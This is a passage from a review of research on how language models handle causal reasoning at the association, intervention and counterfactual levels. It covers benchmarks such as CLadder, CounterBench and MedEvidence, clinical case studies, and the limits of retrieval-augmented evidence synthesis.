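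In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered benchmark problems by changing the numbers, adding irrelevant facts, or appending a new assumption that overrode an earlier one. Models in the GPT, Llama and Phi families were less accurate on the altered problems from all four benchmarks, including CLadder. Changing the numbers doesn't change the method needed to solve a problem, so a drop in accuracy on those problems suggests that the models relied on recall. Adding an assumption also makes a problem longer and harder, which could lower the score of even a model that reasons properly.

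Clarke and colleagues' recommendations include keeping the generator private and always reporting how well a simple classifier does on the same items. Both would make future scores easier to interpret. Including many items in which the shortcut and the correct calculation give opposite answers would also help.

### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also tested GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on a second benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with invented names such as "Ziklo". A simple question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on along a chain to Y, and then asks whether Y would occur without X. Harder questions change two events at once or add a confounder. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no, so guessing would score about 50%. The models all scored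 between 48.6% and 52.2%.

Other results make it hard to believe that models scoring over 90% on CLadder cannot follow a chain of causes, as this finding would imply if taken at face value. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, switching from direct questions to the CausalCoT prompt raised the much older GPT-4o's score from 52.8% to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 51.9% to 74.2%. With a more elaborate procedure, in which the model checks its steps and goes back when one fails, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 89.9%.

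The answer format is probably part of the explanation. Clarke and colleagues told the models to reply with one word, which leaves no room for working. GPT-4o scored 52.2% in this format, almost the same as Chen and colleagues' direct score. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored at chance with reasoning switched on, when they could work through the problem before answering.

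A model may also have given the same answer to nearly every question, which on a balanced test produces a score of about 50%. Chen and colleagues saw this with GPT-4o mini on four of their five question types. One possible cause is the wording. Under the answer key, "X causes V1" means that V1 never happens without X, which is not what the phrase ordinarily means. A model that allowed for other causes could disagree with the key on a large share of the items while reasoning correctly. Clarke and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and a count of yes and no answers would help to test whether the model gave mostly one answer.

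CounterBench has surface patterns too. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, despite scoring at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. It does not reason through causal chains, so it must have relied on some regularity in the wording. The language models' chance-level scores are therefore weak evidence about what they can do, but they do show that a reviewer could get a useless answer from a capable model by asking in the wrong way.

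### Rung collapse

Chang and Geng use the term *rung collapse* for answering a question on one rung with reasoning from a lower one. A model would do this if it recommended percutaneous removal of kidney stones because of its higher unadjusted success rate. They argue that ordinary training does not discourage rung collapse. When association and intervention happen to give the same answer, rewarding correct answers reinforces the faulty method as much as the sound one.

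As evidence, they tested five models on 500 interventional questions from CLadder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 68.9%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 62.3%, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.4%. All five scored below the 90% exceeded in Clarke and colleagues' study, but the two tests differed in several ways.

Chang and Geng's prompt asked for a yes or no before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before replying had to answer before doing any arithmetic. Their models were also older or smaller than the top scorers in the other study. Average scores on "interventional" items can also vary widely with the mix of question types. In Clarke and colleagues' data, an early version of GPT-4 scored 98.5% on average treatment effects, 62.5% on collider questions and 37.8% on back-door adjustment.

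Chang and Geng count every wrong answer on the CLadder test as a rung collapse, so the 31.1% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 100% minus its accuracy of 68.9%. The test does not separate rung collapse from other errors, and some of the wrong answers may come from arithmetic mistakes or misread questions.

The main test is better suited to the purpose because it uses 1,360 everyday and historical scenarios in which the associational answer is deliberately wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 17.3% of them, GPT-5.2 on 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.9%. Rung collapse was uncommon in the better models, though a model that tends to reject causal claims might also do well on such a test.

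There were only six scenarios that all six models got wrong, and some of those are debatable. In one, a character suspects that a training programme only seemed to work because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The models endorsed this reasoning, but according to the answer key they should not have, because without a control group nobody can show that regression to the mean explains the improvement.

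Chang and Geng also found that GPT-4 Turbo could correct some of its errors. When asked "Are you sure?" about 170 scenarios it had got wrong, it corrected 52.9%. It corrected 64.1% when a second model, which did not have the right answers, pointed out causal weaknesses such as an unexamined confounder. In the corrected cases, GPT-4 Turbo could apply the causal principle but had not done so unprompted.

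### Larger systems and open-ended questions

CLadder's causal systems are small. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) used systems of up to ten variables and gave the model each system's complete mechanism as computer code. The questions were about interventions or counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 got 44.7% right when the variables had nonsense names and 60.9% when the variables were medical. With nonsense names, it did about equally well on interventions (45.0%) and counterfactuals (44.4%).

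An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right value for every variable in the system, and for counterfactuals it also had to infer the unobserved background factors. A model with an independent 92% chance of getting each of ten variables right would get all ten right only 43% of the time. Astorga and colleagues did not hold the models' settings constant, so the scores may also understate what GPT-5.5 can do with more time to reason.

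The higher score for medical names could mean that familiar content helps the model, but the medical systems also had different mechanisms from the nonsense ones, which used values that are easy to confuse, such as "XQ" and "xq". A fair comparison would change only the names.

All these tests supply the causal premises. In a literature review, much of the causal structure is unstated, and the reader has to fill it in. WhatIfBench comes closer to that situation, though it isn't a medical test. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents its 220 open-ended questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. No single answer is correct. GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into causal links and checks what share of them the answer's own text supports, then marks the answer against a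 list of requirements for that question. The score is the average of the two results.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. The other three models scored between 52 and 55. Models generally did better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a causal gap, meaning that the model stated a consequence without explaining how it would come about. About half of GPT-5.5's weak answers had this fault, compared with 60% to 70% of the other models'. In 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the others', the model stopped following the premise and reverted to real-world conditions.

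The score of 64.6 combines the share of supported links with marks out of ten, so it does not mean that the model got a third of the questions wrong. Wang and colleagues give no score for human experts answering the same questions. The judge's scores correlate fairly well with those of human raters (0.83, against 0.94 between raters), but the judge checks whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true. It also belongs to the same model family as the top-scoring model. Still, the causal gaps are a practical concern for evidence synthesis, where a fluent account of how a treatment works can hide a missing step.

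The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have since been released. Astorga and colleagues say language models already surpass human performance in mathematics, so low scores on short chains of yes-or-no causes are a poor measure of what current models can do. The best results so far suggest that leading models can usually solve small causal problems they have not seen before if they have complete premises and time to reason.

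## How models answer clinical questions at each rung

A program can compute the correct answers to CLadder's questions because each one describes a complete causal system. Clinical questions rarely do, so researchers have to find the correct answers another way, usually by asking clinicians, and few have tried. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, reviewed work on medical language models and found that most of it measures accuracy, while very few studies examine how the models reach their conclusions.

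Two clinical studies include questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. The studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Ninety-nine questions about blood tests

Bhasuran and colleagues generated 99 questions, 33 for each rung, about eight common blood tests such as HbA1c, creatinine and LDL cholesterol. Each question concerned a factor that may affect the test result, such as smoking, age or obesity. GPT-o1, an early reasoning model from December 2024, and Llama 3.2, a small open model, answered all of them. Four medically trained raters marked each answer right or wrong and graded its explanation from 1 (highly reliable) to 5 (highly unreliable).

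| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that most raters accepted, both models together | 45 of 66 (68%) | 60 of 66 (91%) | 54 of 66 (82%) |
| AUROC, GPT-o1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, Llama 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, normally measures how well a test separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. GPT-o1 scored lowest on association, and association also came last in the raters' votes. Llama scored lowest on counterfactuals, by 0.01. The abstract by Bhasuran and colleagues incorrectly says that both models did worst on counterfactuals.

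These AUROC figures show how closely individual raters followed the group, not how often the models were right, because Bhasuran and colleagues compared each rater's marks with the majority vote of the four raters. With right-or-wrong marks, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the answers accepted by the majority that a given rater also accepted, and the answers rejected by the majority that the rater also rejected. For GPT-o1's counterfactuals, these shares were 0.93 and 0.75, which average 0.84. A model could get many questions wrong and still score close to 1 if the raters agreed on which ones.

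The second share depends on very few answers, because most raters rejected only three counterfactual answers from the two models combined. GPT-o1's 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.50 across the four raters, so three raters matched every rejection and the fourth matched none. Most likely, GPT-o1 had only one rejected answer. If so, changing a single mark would have moved its counterfactual AUROC from 0.84 to about 0.97.

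The remark about counterfactuals may come from another figure, an agreement rate of 0.04 on the 24 counterfactual questions with the answer "altered outcome". This appears to be how often the two models chose the same label, since 0.04 is about 1 in 24. The prompt offered "altered outcome" as a possible answer, and GPT-o1 used it, but Llama often seems to have written something else, such as "decrease", even when its answer was equivalent.

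### Would her HbA1c still be 8.2?

One of these questions is whether the 61-year-old smoker with an HbA1c of 8.2 would still have that value if she had never smoked. GPT-o1 answered "altered outcome", explaining that smoking is a risk factor for insulin resistance and that her HbA1c would probably have been lower, "assuming other factors remain constant". Llama answered "decrease" for much the same reason.

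A full answer needs a model of how smoking affects HbA1c. The simplest is

HbA1c = *a* + *b* × smoking + *u*,

where smoking is 1 for a smoker and 0 for someone who never smoked, *b* is the effect of smoking, and *u* stands for everything else that makes this patient differ from others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use her actual result to find her own *u*, which is 8.2 − *a* − *b*.
2. Set smoking to 0 and keep her *u* as it is.
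3. Recompute her HbA1c, which comes to 8.2 − *b*.

Without smoking, her HbA1c would have been 8.0 if *b* were 0.2, and 7.2 if *b* were 1. Both values of *b* are invented, and both results are above 6.5, the usual threshold for diabetes.

The model also assumes that smoking affects everyone equally. If the effect varies, even a perfect estimate of the average leaves a range of possible answers for this woman, as it did for the patient whose kidney stone surgery succeeded. The direction of the effect on her is also uncertain, because smoking tends to suppress appetite. If she hadn't smoked, she might have weighed more, which could have raised her HbA1c.

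GPT-o1's proviso that all other factors stay constant causes a further problem. Insulin resistance is one of those factors and a mediator, because smoking raises HbA1c partly through it. Keeping her insulin resistance constant would remove most of the effect that GPT-o1 described.

The question omits her weight, how long she smoked, and any estimate of *b*. The only answer key is the raters' majority vote. The wording also makes "altered outcome" almost certain to be correct, since any effect, however small and in either direction, would change her HbA1c from 8.2. Asking how much lower her HbA1c would have been, or whether it would have been below 6.5, would test much more.

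### HIV scenarios written by models

In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) had models both write and answer the questions. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, a large open model, a long prompt that explained the causal ladder. Each model then wrote 30 scenarios, ten per rung, about HIV drugs, their interactions with other medicines and possible side effects. Each scenario came with an explanation and a yes-or-no answer, which was used as the answer key.

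Seven models then answered the 60 questions from a short prompt. Some models ran both through a script and in a chat interface, which made ten set-ups. Each set-up answered every question five times, giving 50 answers per question. Prosperi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.32 for Mistral 7B to 0.96 for Llama 3.3. Different models agreed less, and the best pair from different families, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, reached 0.52. Agreement between Llama 3.3 in the chat interface and Llama 3.3 run by script was only 0.63. Models were slightly less consistent on counterfactual questions than on association questions, but consistency varied much more between models.

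Consistency is a poor guide to correctness, as Prosperi and colleagues stress. Llama 3.3 run by script gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest agreement with the answer key, at 0.15. No model's agreement with the key exceeded about 0.4.

The models were less consistent when given a document. Prosperi and colleagues attached one of six documents to each question, such as treatment guidelines or a paper on drug interactions, and asked the model to consider it carefully. Self-agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.96 to 0.78 for Llama 3.3, and agreement with the answer key did not improve overall. The document may not account for the whole drop, because the longer prompt also asked for a brief explanation and the short one did not. A drop is also not necessarily bad, since a good document could move a model away from an answer it had consistently gotten wrong. Still,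 the result does not support the idea that a relevant document is enough to make a model's causal answers more dependable.

Six experts, three physicians and three with doctorates in pharmacy, rated the scenarios together with the answers and explanations. A score of 1 meant nonsensical or wrong, 3 meant naive or only partly accurate, and 5 meant highly sound.

| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
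|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expert rating (standard deviation) | 3.55 (0.86) | 3.34 (0.79) | 3.37 (0.70) |
| Agreement among experts, Kendall's *W* (95% confidence interval) | 0.54 (0.36–0.69) | 0.46 (0.31–0.60) | 0.33 (0.20–0.46) |

The ratings hardly differ by rung. Agreement among the experts fell more clearly, though the confidence intervals overlap. Kendall's *W* is 1 when all raters rank the items in the same order and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It also tends to fall when the items are of similar quality, so a value of 0.33 does not necessarily mean the experts held opposing views about counterfactuals.

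Some of the scenarios contained errors. GPT-4o wrote that the HIV drug dolutegravir raises levels of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but one expert pointed out that the two do not interact. Llama 3.3 cited an HIV guideline website in every explanation, although it had no internet access and the explanations did not disclose this.

### Did atorvastatin cause the muscle disease?

In one counterfactual scenario, a 30-year-old with HIV and "a history of muscle disease" takes the HIV drug bictegravir. The patient starts atorvastatin for a suspected lipid disorder and then develops myopathy (muscle disease). The question is whether the patient would have avoided the myopathy without atorvastatin, or with a different lipid-lowering drug. The answer in the key is "no". Of the 50 answers to the short prompt, 43 were "yes" and seven were "uncertain".

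The answer key depends on the fact that bictegravir and atorvastatin do not interact. But several experts noted that atorvastatin can cause myopathy by itself, so the lack of an interaction doesn't answer the question.

What matters is the probability that this patient would have stayed well without the drug, given that they took it and fell ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of similar patients develop myopathy on atorvastatin and 1% do so without it. Assume also that nothing confounds the comparison and that atorvastatin never prevents myopathy. Tian and Pearl's formula then gives

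(5% − 1%) / 5% = 80%,

so the best answer would be "probably yes". Now suppose that this patient's muscle disease makes myopathy likely anyway, with a risk of 4% without the drug and 5% with it. The probability falls to 20%, and the best answer becomes "probably no".

The nature of the earlier muscle disease could therefore reverse the answer, but the scenario does not specify it, and two experts complained about the omission. A clinician would also want to know whether the symptoms eased after the patient stopped taking atorvastatin. The type of the different drug matters too, because another statin might carry much the same risk while a drug of another kind might not. "Uncertain" is the most defensible reply to the question as written, but the scoring counted it as a disagreement with the answer key.

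A matching interventional question is whether starting atorvastatin would increase the risk of myopathy in such a patient. The key is again "no", but 47 of 50 answers were "yes". Atorvastatin carries its own risk of myopathy, so the 47 were right, and errors in the key explain part of the models' low agreement with it. Prosperi and colleagues accept that the key's generated answers may not be a reliable standard, and suggest that their prompt, which focused on drug interactions, led the models to ignore the risks of each drug alone.

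### What agreement with experts measures

All but one of the experts gave the atorvastatin counterfactual a high score, even though some remarked that the drug raises the risk by itself. They may have judged the answer as a statement about drug interactions, which is correct. The other expert judged it as an answer to the question in the scenario and gave it a low score.

In a similar case from the blood-test study, GPT-o1 was asked what quitting smoking would do to LDL cholesterol and replied that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on it. Llama, asked about a 53-year-old man who quits, predicted that his LDL would decrease. All four raters accepted both answers and gave Llama's explanation full marks. The answers could both be right if the patients or the time spans differed enough, but it is at least as likely that the raters were approving any explanation that sounded medically reasonable.

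Whether a trial can settle a disagreement among experts depends on the rung. If two experts disagree about whether atorvastatin raises the risk of myopathy, a large enough trial could show which of them is right. If they disagree about whether one patient would have stayed well without it, they may know all the same facts and differ only in what they assume about the patient. As with the kidney stone patient, a larger trial would not settle that. A majority vote then records which assumption is more common among the raters, and a model that agrees with the majority has given a plausible answer that may be wrong.

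Expert review is still useful because it caught the simvastatin error and would catch a counterfactual that relied on a nonexistent mechanism. In other cases, a better answer key would give the range of answers the evidence allows and the assumption needed to narrow it.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) partly takes this approach. Raters judge whether a causal claim is defensible and suits the question, and the rung is only a descriptive label. An answer that confuses association with the effect of an intervention gets 2 out of 5. An answer gets 4 only if the available information supports the claim and the answer states its important limitations. An answer to the atorvastatin question could score well if it explained why the earlier muscle disease matters, but a bare "yes" or "no" could not.

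### No stable order of difficulty

If each rung of the causal ladder were harder than the one below it, scores should fall from association to intervention to counterfactual in every study. Two 2026 tests of newer models come close to this pattern, but neither is clinical.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has one question per level for each of 4,145 short passages, so differences between passages cannot explain differences between levels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used 454 short cases containing common causal traps such as confounding. The table shows their results alongside those of the two clinical studies.

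| Study and measure | Level 1 | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhasuran and colleagues, answers that most raters accepted | 68% | 91% | 82% |
| Prosperi and colleagues, mean AUROC against the generated key, ten set-ups | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5 accuracy | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro accuracy | 94% | 82% | 73% |
| Chang, GPT-5.2 accuracy | 95% | 88% | 60% |
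| Chang, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accuracy | 80% | 97% | 56% |

Models do worst on counterfactuals in every row except the first. But the rows are less comparable than they look, because the first level is a different task in each study. At that level, Li and colleagues ask the model to find a cause that the passage states or implies, which is mostly a reading task. Chang asks whether an observed association is causal, which is already a question about intervention.

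Some of Bhasuran and colleagues' association questions compare two individuals. One asks whether a 54-year-old smoker with an HbA1c of 6.2 has a higher HbA1c than a 24-year-old non-smoker, without giving the younger woman's result. Group data can make one answer likely but cannot show that it is correct. The interventional questions often have a familiar answer, such as that quitting smoking is good for you. These differences may explain why models scored lowest on association in their study.

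The answer key also affects how hard the counterfactuals appear. Chang allows a counterfactual claim to be judged valid, invalid, or conditional, which means the case omits something needed to decide. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang calls this paralysis, which may be right, since a model that gives nearly always the same answer is not distinguishing between cases. But "conditional" is often the correct answer when a case leaves out important facts, and Chang acknowledges that judgements about ambiguity are inherently subjective.

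Accuracy does not have to fall steeply at higher rungs when a program computes the answer key. The recent reasoning models that Clarke and colleagues tested regularly scored above 90% on CLadder as a whole, which leaves little room for a large drop on its counterfactual questions, although surface patterns in the questions may have helped. Together, the studies do not show that one rung is generally harder for models than another. How much the question leaves unstated and who or what decides the right answer seem to matter at least as much as the rung.

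### Edited patient cases in newer clinical tests

Clinical tests from 2026 have used more recent models, but in them "counterfactual" usually means that researchers change a detail in a patient's description and check whether the model changes its answer. In *MedEinst* (2026), for instance, the changed detail is an item in the patient's medical history. The changed description is effectively of a second patient, so the model doesn't have to work out what would have happened to the first, as it would for a rung 3 question.

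Another test, *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), takes its correct answers from published prescribing guidance, a firmer standard than the raters' votes. Some of its 467 questions ask whether a drug is safe for a given patient. Others change the patient's age, kidney function or pregnancy status so that a safety rule starts or stops applying. Average accuracy across 28 models was 63.6% on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, fell from 87.7% to 69.9%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 52.5%.

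Many models kept giving a warning after the reason for it was gone. GPT-5.2 answered 63% of questions correctly when a change made a rule apply, but only 43% when a change made it stop applying. Hou and colleagues found that models often mentioned the new detail in their explanations but still gave the old answer. The question format may explain part of the gap, because the correct choice after a rule stops applying is often "none of the above", which models may be less likely to pick. Not all models had this problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on both types of question (75% and 78%).

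In a smaller test, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. For one question about a drug dose, doubling the patient's weight was enough. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, did best with 63.3%, well below its 87.1% accuracy on the original questions. The evidence is weak, because language models judged nearly everything and no clinician checked their verdicts. The target answer was also just the first alternative on the list, and in some cases no small change may make it correct.

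## Finding relevant studies versus establishing a causal claim

In the HIV study, the researchers chose a relevant document for each question themselves, and the models' agreement with the answer key still did not improve overall. In a literature review, a program also has to find the documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems do this automatically, but their searches can return papers on the right subject and still miss the ones that would justify a causal conclusion. Their answers tend to look well supported anyway because they come with citations.

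### How a search ranks studies

Before anyone asks a question, the program splits each paper into passages, often a few hundred words long. It then indexes them, sometimes in two ways, as in *SciRet* (2026). A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

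When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector *q* and compares it with each passage vector *p*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

Many systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the top results. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the first search as a way to miss as little as possible and the reranker as a closer check of relevance. The program then pastes the best passages into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

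Retrieval can lose information that a reviewer needs. Splitting a paper into passages may put "exercisers lost less memory" in one passage and "we did not adjust for severity of dementia" in another, and only the first resembles the question. Ranking also lists two papers about the same trial as separate results. Some systems remove near-duplicate passages, but two papers on one trial can be worded very differently. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, which Polzak and colleagues use as an example, covers five trials reported in 12 records. Counting one trial as two equal, independent ones would make its confidence interval about 29% too narrow.

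An invented example shows how a weaker study can rank above a stronger one. The question is "Does exercise slow memory loss in people with dementia?" For simplicity, each vector records only which words are present, ignoring common ones such as "with" and "not" and treating "slow" and "slower" as the same word. That leaves six words in the question and eight in each passage.

| Passage | Words shared with the question | Similarity |
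|---|---|---|
| Cohort study: "Among people with dementia, regular exercise predicted slower memory loss." | 6 | 6/√(6 × 8) = 0.87 |
| Randomised trial: "Aerobic training did not change cognitive scores in randomised patients with dementia." | 1 | 1/√(6 × 8) = 0.14 |

Suppose that exercise has no effect, and that memory stays stable for a year in 60% of patients with mild dementia and 30% of those with severe dementia. If 70% of the exercisers but only 30% of the others have mild dementia, memory will stay stable in 51% of exercisers and 39% of non-exercisers. The cohort study's sentence would be true, but a model that treated it as evidence of an effect would report a benefit that does not exist.

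A real embedding would narrow the gap, because it places "aerobic training" near "exercise", and it might reverse the order, but it would not rank the trial higher for being randomised. In the word-count version, a trial report with the cohort study's exact wording plus the word "randomised" would score lower than the cohort study, at 0.82. If the question included "in randomised trials", the cohort study would still outscore the actual trial by 0.75 to 0.25.

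### Is retrieval alone insufficient?

The argument that finding relevant studies differs from establishing a causal claim rests on three premises: similarity between texts reflects their topic, a study's topic does not indicate its design, and a causal conclusion depends on that design. Each premise is open to challenge, and developers have proposed fixes that would weaken the argument.

Embedding similarity roughly tracks topic. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that embedding searches rank passages by learned similarity to the question, so they can return passages that are on topic but lack the necessary evidence. In one case, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study was about how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe.

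Sometimes a search gets even the topic wrong. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, Kim and colleagues' system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. But words like "randomised" do affect an embedding, so similarity must carry some information about study design. Researchers could measure how much by counting how often a search ranks a trial above a cohort study on the same topic. However, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 157 health-care studies had evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer.

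Topic and design are easier to separate. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, labels records by publication type, and users can limit a search to records labelled as randomised trials. Where labels are missing, a model can supply them. *Med-R³* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to sort each document into one of six levels, from meta-analyses and systematic reviews down to background information and expert opinion. Either method would remove the cohort study from the dementia example and leave the trial.

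Filtering by study design is therefore a good fix for that example, but a design label does not show whether a third of the participants in a randomised trial dropped out, or whether the researchers in a cohort study adjusted for severity. A strict filter would also discard cohort studies where they are the best evidence available, as they often are for harms too rare to show up in trials. Two reports of the same trial would both pass the filter, although a program could link them if both give the trial's registration number.

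A reranker could be trained to prefer stronger study designs. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on experts' judgements of relevance, and combining it with better search queries improved accuracy. However, the experts marked a passage as relevant if it contained a fact needed for the answer, whatever kind of study the fact came from.

The remaining fix is to give the model whole papers, which include the methods as well as the results. How well this works depends on the model. In Polzak and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points when given full texts where available, while the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 70B did 24.8 points better with abstracts alone. Extra material can also distract a model. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), mixing 20 unrelated documents with the retrieved ones cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, from 66% to 26%.

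The third claim, that a causal conclusion depends on study design, also holds for observational studies, since their conclusions depend on which confounders the researchers measured. But the model doesn't have to judge the design itself if it can find a systematic review in which researchers have already done so. It therefore needs to be tested separately with only the original studies and with the ability to look up a finished review.

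### MedEvidence: the right studies without a search

MedEvidence, a benchmark by Polzak and colleagues, gives the model the studies that Cochrane reviewers used, so the model doesn't have to search for them. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers 62% of the time. Three annotators wrote the benchmark's 284 multiple-choice questions. To keep the questions answerable, they dropped any for which studies with usable numbers made up less than 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

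The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V3's score was 56.4% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 was close behind at 60.4%. Models with more than 70 billion parameters did little better than those with 70 billion. Extra training on medical text did not improve scores and often lowered them, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they were reluctant to choose. Accuracy also rose with the certainty reviewers assigned to the evidence. These may be largely the same finding, because the "uncertain effect" questions are concentrated where certainty is low.

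All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong, and two of those show how a model can have the right paper and still draw the wrong conclusion. One question is whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue compared with placebo, based on a single trial in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly from its starting level in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 answered "lower". But randomisation supports comparing the two groups with each other, not comparing each group with its own starting level. When the reviewers compared the groups directly, they found no difference. The abstract did not give the placebo group's numbers, so readers could not have repeated that calculation from it, but a careful reader would have noticed that the trial had reported the wrong comparison.

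The other question is whether daily testing of schoolchildren exposed to COVID-19 leads to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the trial found similar rates of symptomatic infection. But the question was about all infections, and the reviewers called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The full text was freely available, so better retrieval would not have helped.

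Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models don't assess weak evidence critically. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because DeepSeek V3 also produced the agreement labels: a study counted as agreeing if the model gave the reviewers' answer after reading that study alone. For a question based on one study, "full agreement" therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 could answer it. Where several studies all differ from the review, the model may have failed to pool their results rather than to assess them critically, since several small trials can each be inconclusive but show an effect when combined.

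Polzak and colleagues also tested an expert-guided prompt that told the models how to appraise evidence. Each model summarised every paper's design, population and level of evidence, using a ranking from reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion, and then answered from the summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. This does not show that considering study design is useless, because the models answered from their own summaries instead of the papers and may have lost details they needed. Most of the papers were also presumably randomised trials, so a ranking by design would have separated few of them.

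The scoring was strict about format. On one question about newborn deaths, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "lower" but lost the point for adding formatting marks around the word. Format explains only part of the low scores, because on average 58% of the validly formatted answers were correct.

MedEvidence now mainly shows what models could do in early 2025, and no rerun on 2026 models appears to have been published. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) used a similar design but tested models of about the same age. The models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies, and other models scored these conclusions out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 3.17. It did as well when it had to search a collection in which 91% of the abstracts were irrelevant as when it was given exactly the right ones, so search did not limit its score.

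### Looking up a finished review

Newer tests let agents search for themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked models the questions behind 268 recent Cochrane reviews. A judge model broke each answer into separate facts and compared them with the review. The F1 score combines precision (how much of the answer the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions) and recall (how much of the review's conclusion the answer covers). Some models answered from memory, then with a search that could find the review, and then with the review blocked from the search.

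| Model | From memory | Search, review available | Search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Searching helped most of the models when they could find the finished review. With the review blocked, none did much better than it had from memory, even though the models could still search the rest of the literature. This result may slightly understate how much the other literature helps, because the block also removed web pages that merely mentioned Cochrane.

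The scores probably understate the quality of the answers. With the review blocked, 66% of the facts in GPT-5.1's answers had no support in the review, but only 4.5% contradicted it. Many of the other unsupported facts may be true details that the reviewers left out. Still, the answers contained about 53 facts each, and four in five answers contradicted the review at least once.

Jung and colleagues have since tested newer models on 185 reviews, again with access to the reviews blocked. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at 0.41, and the next model scored 0.32. The reviewers' own conclusions, submitted as answers for 100 of the earlier reviews, scored 0.95, so models could still improve a lot.

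*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) directly examined what happens when an agent reads the Cochrane review a question came from. Four open-weight agents, including Qwen 3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Super, searched two medical databases to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. An answer failed if it scored below 0.6 out of 1. The failure rate was 2.3% when the agent had read the review and 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. Citation penalties caused all 15 failures among agents that had read the review, and none of the 15 was due to a wrong account of the evidence.

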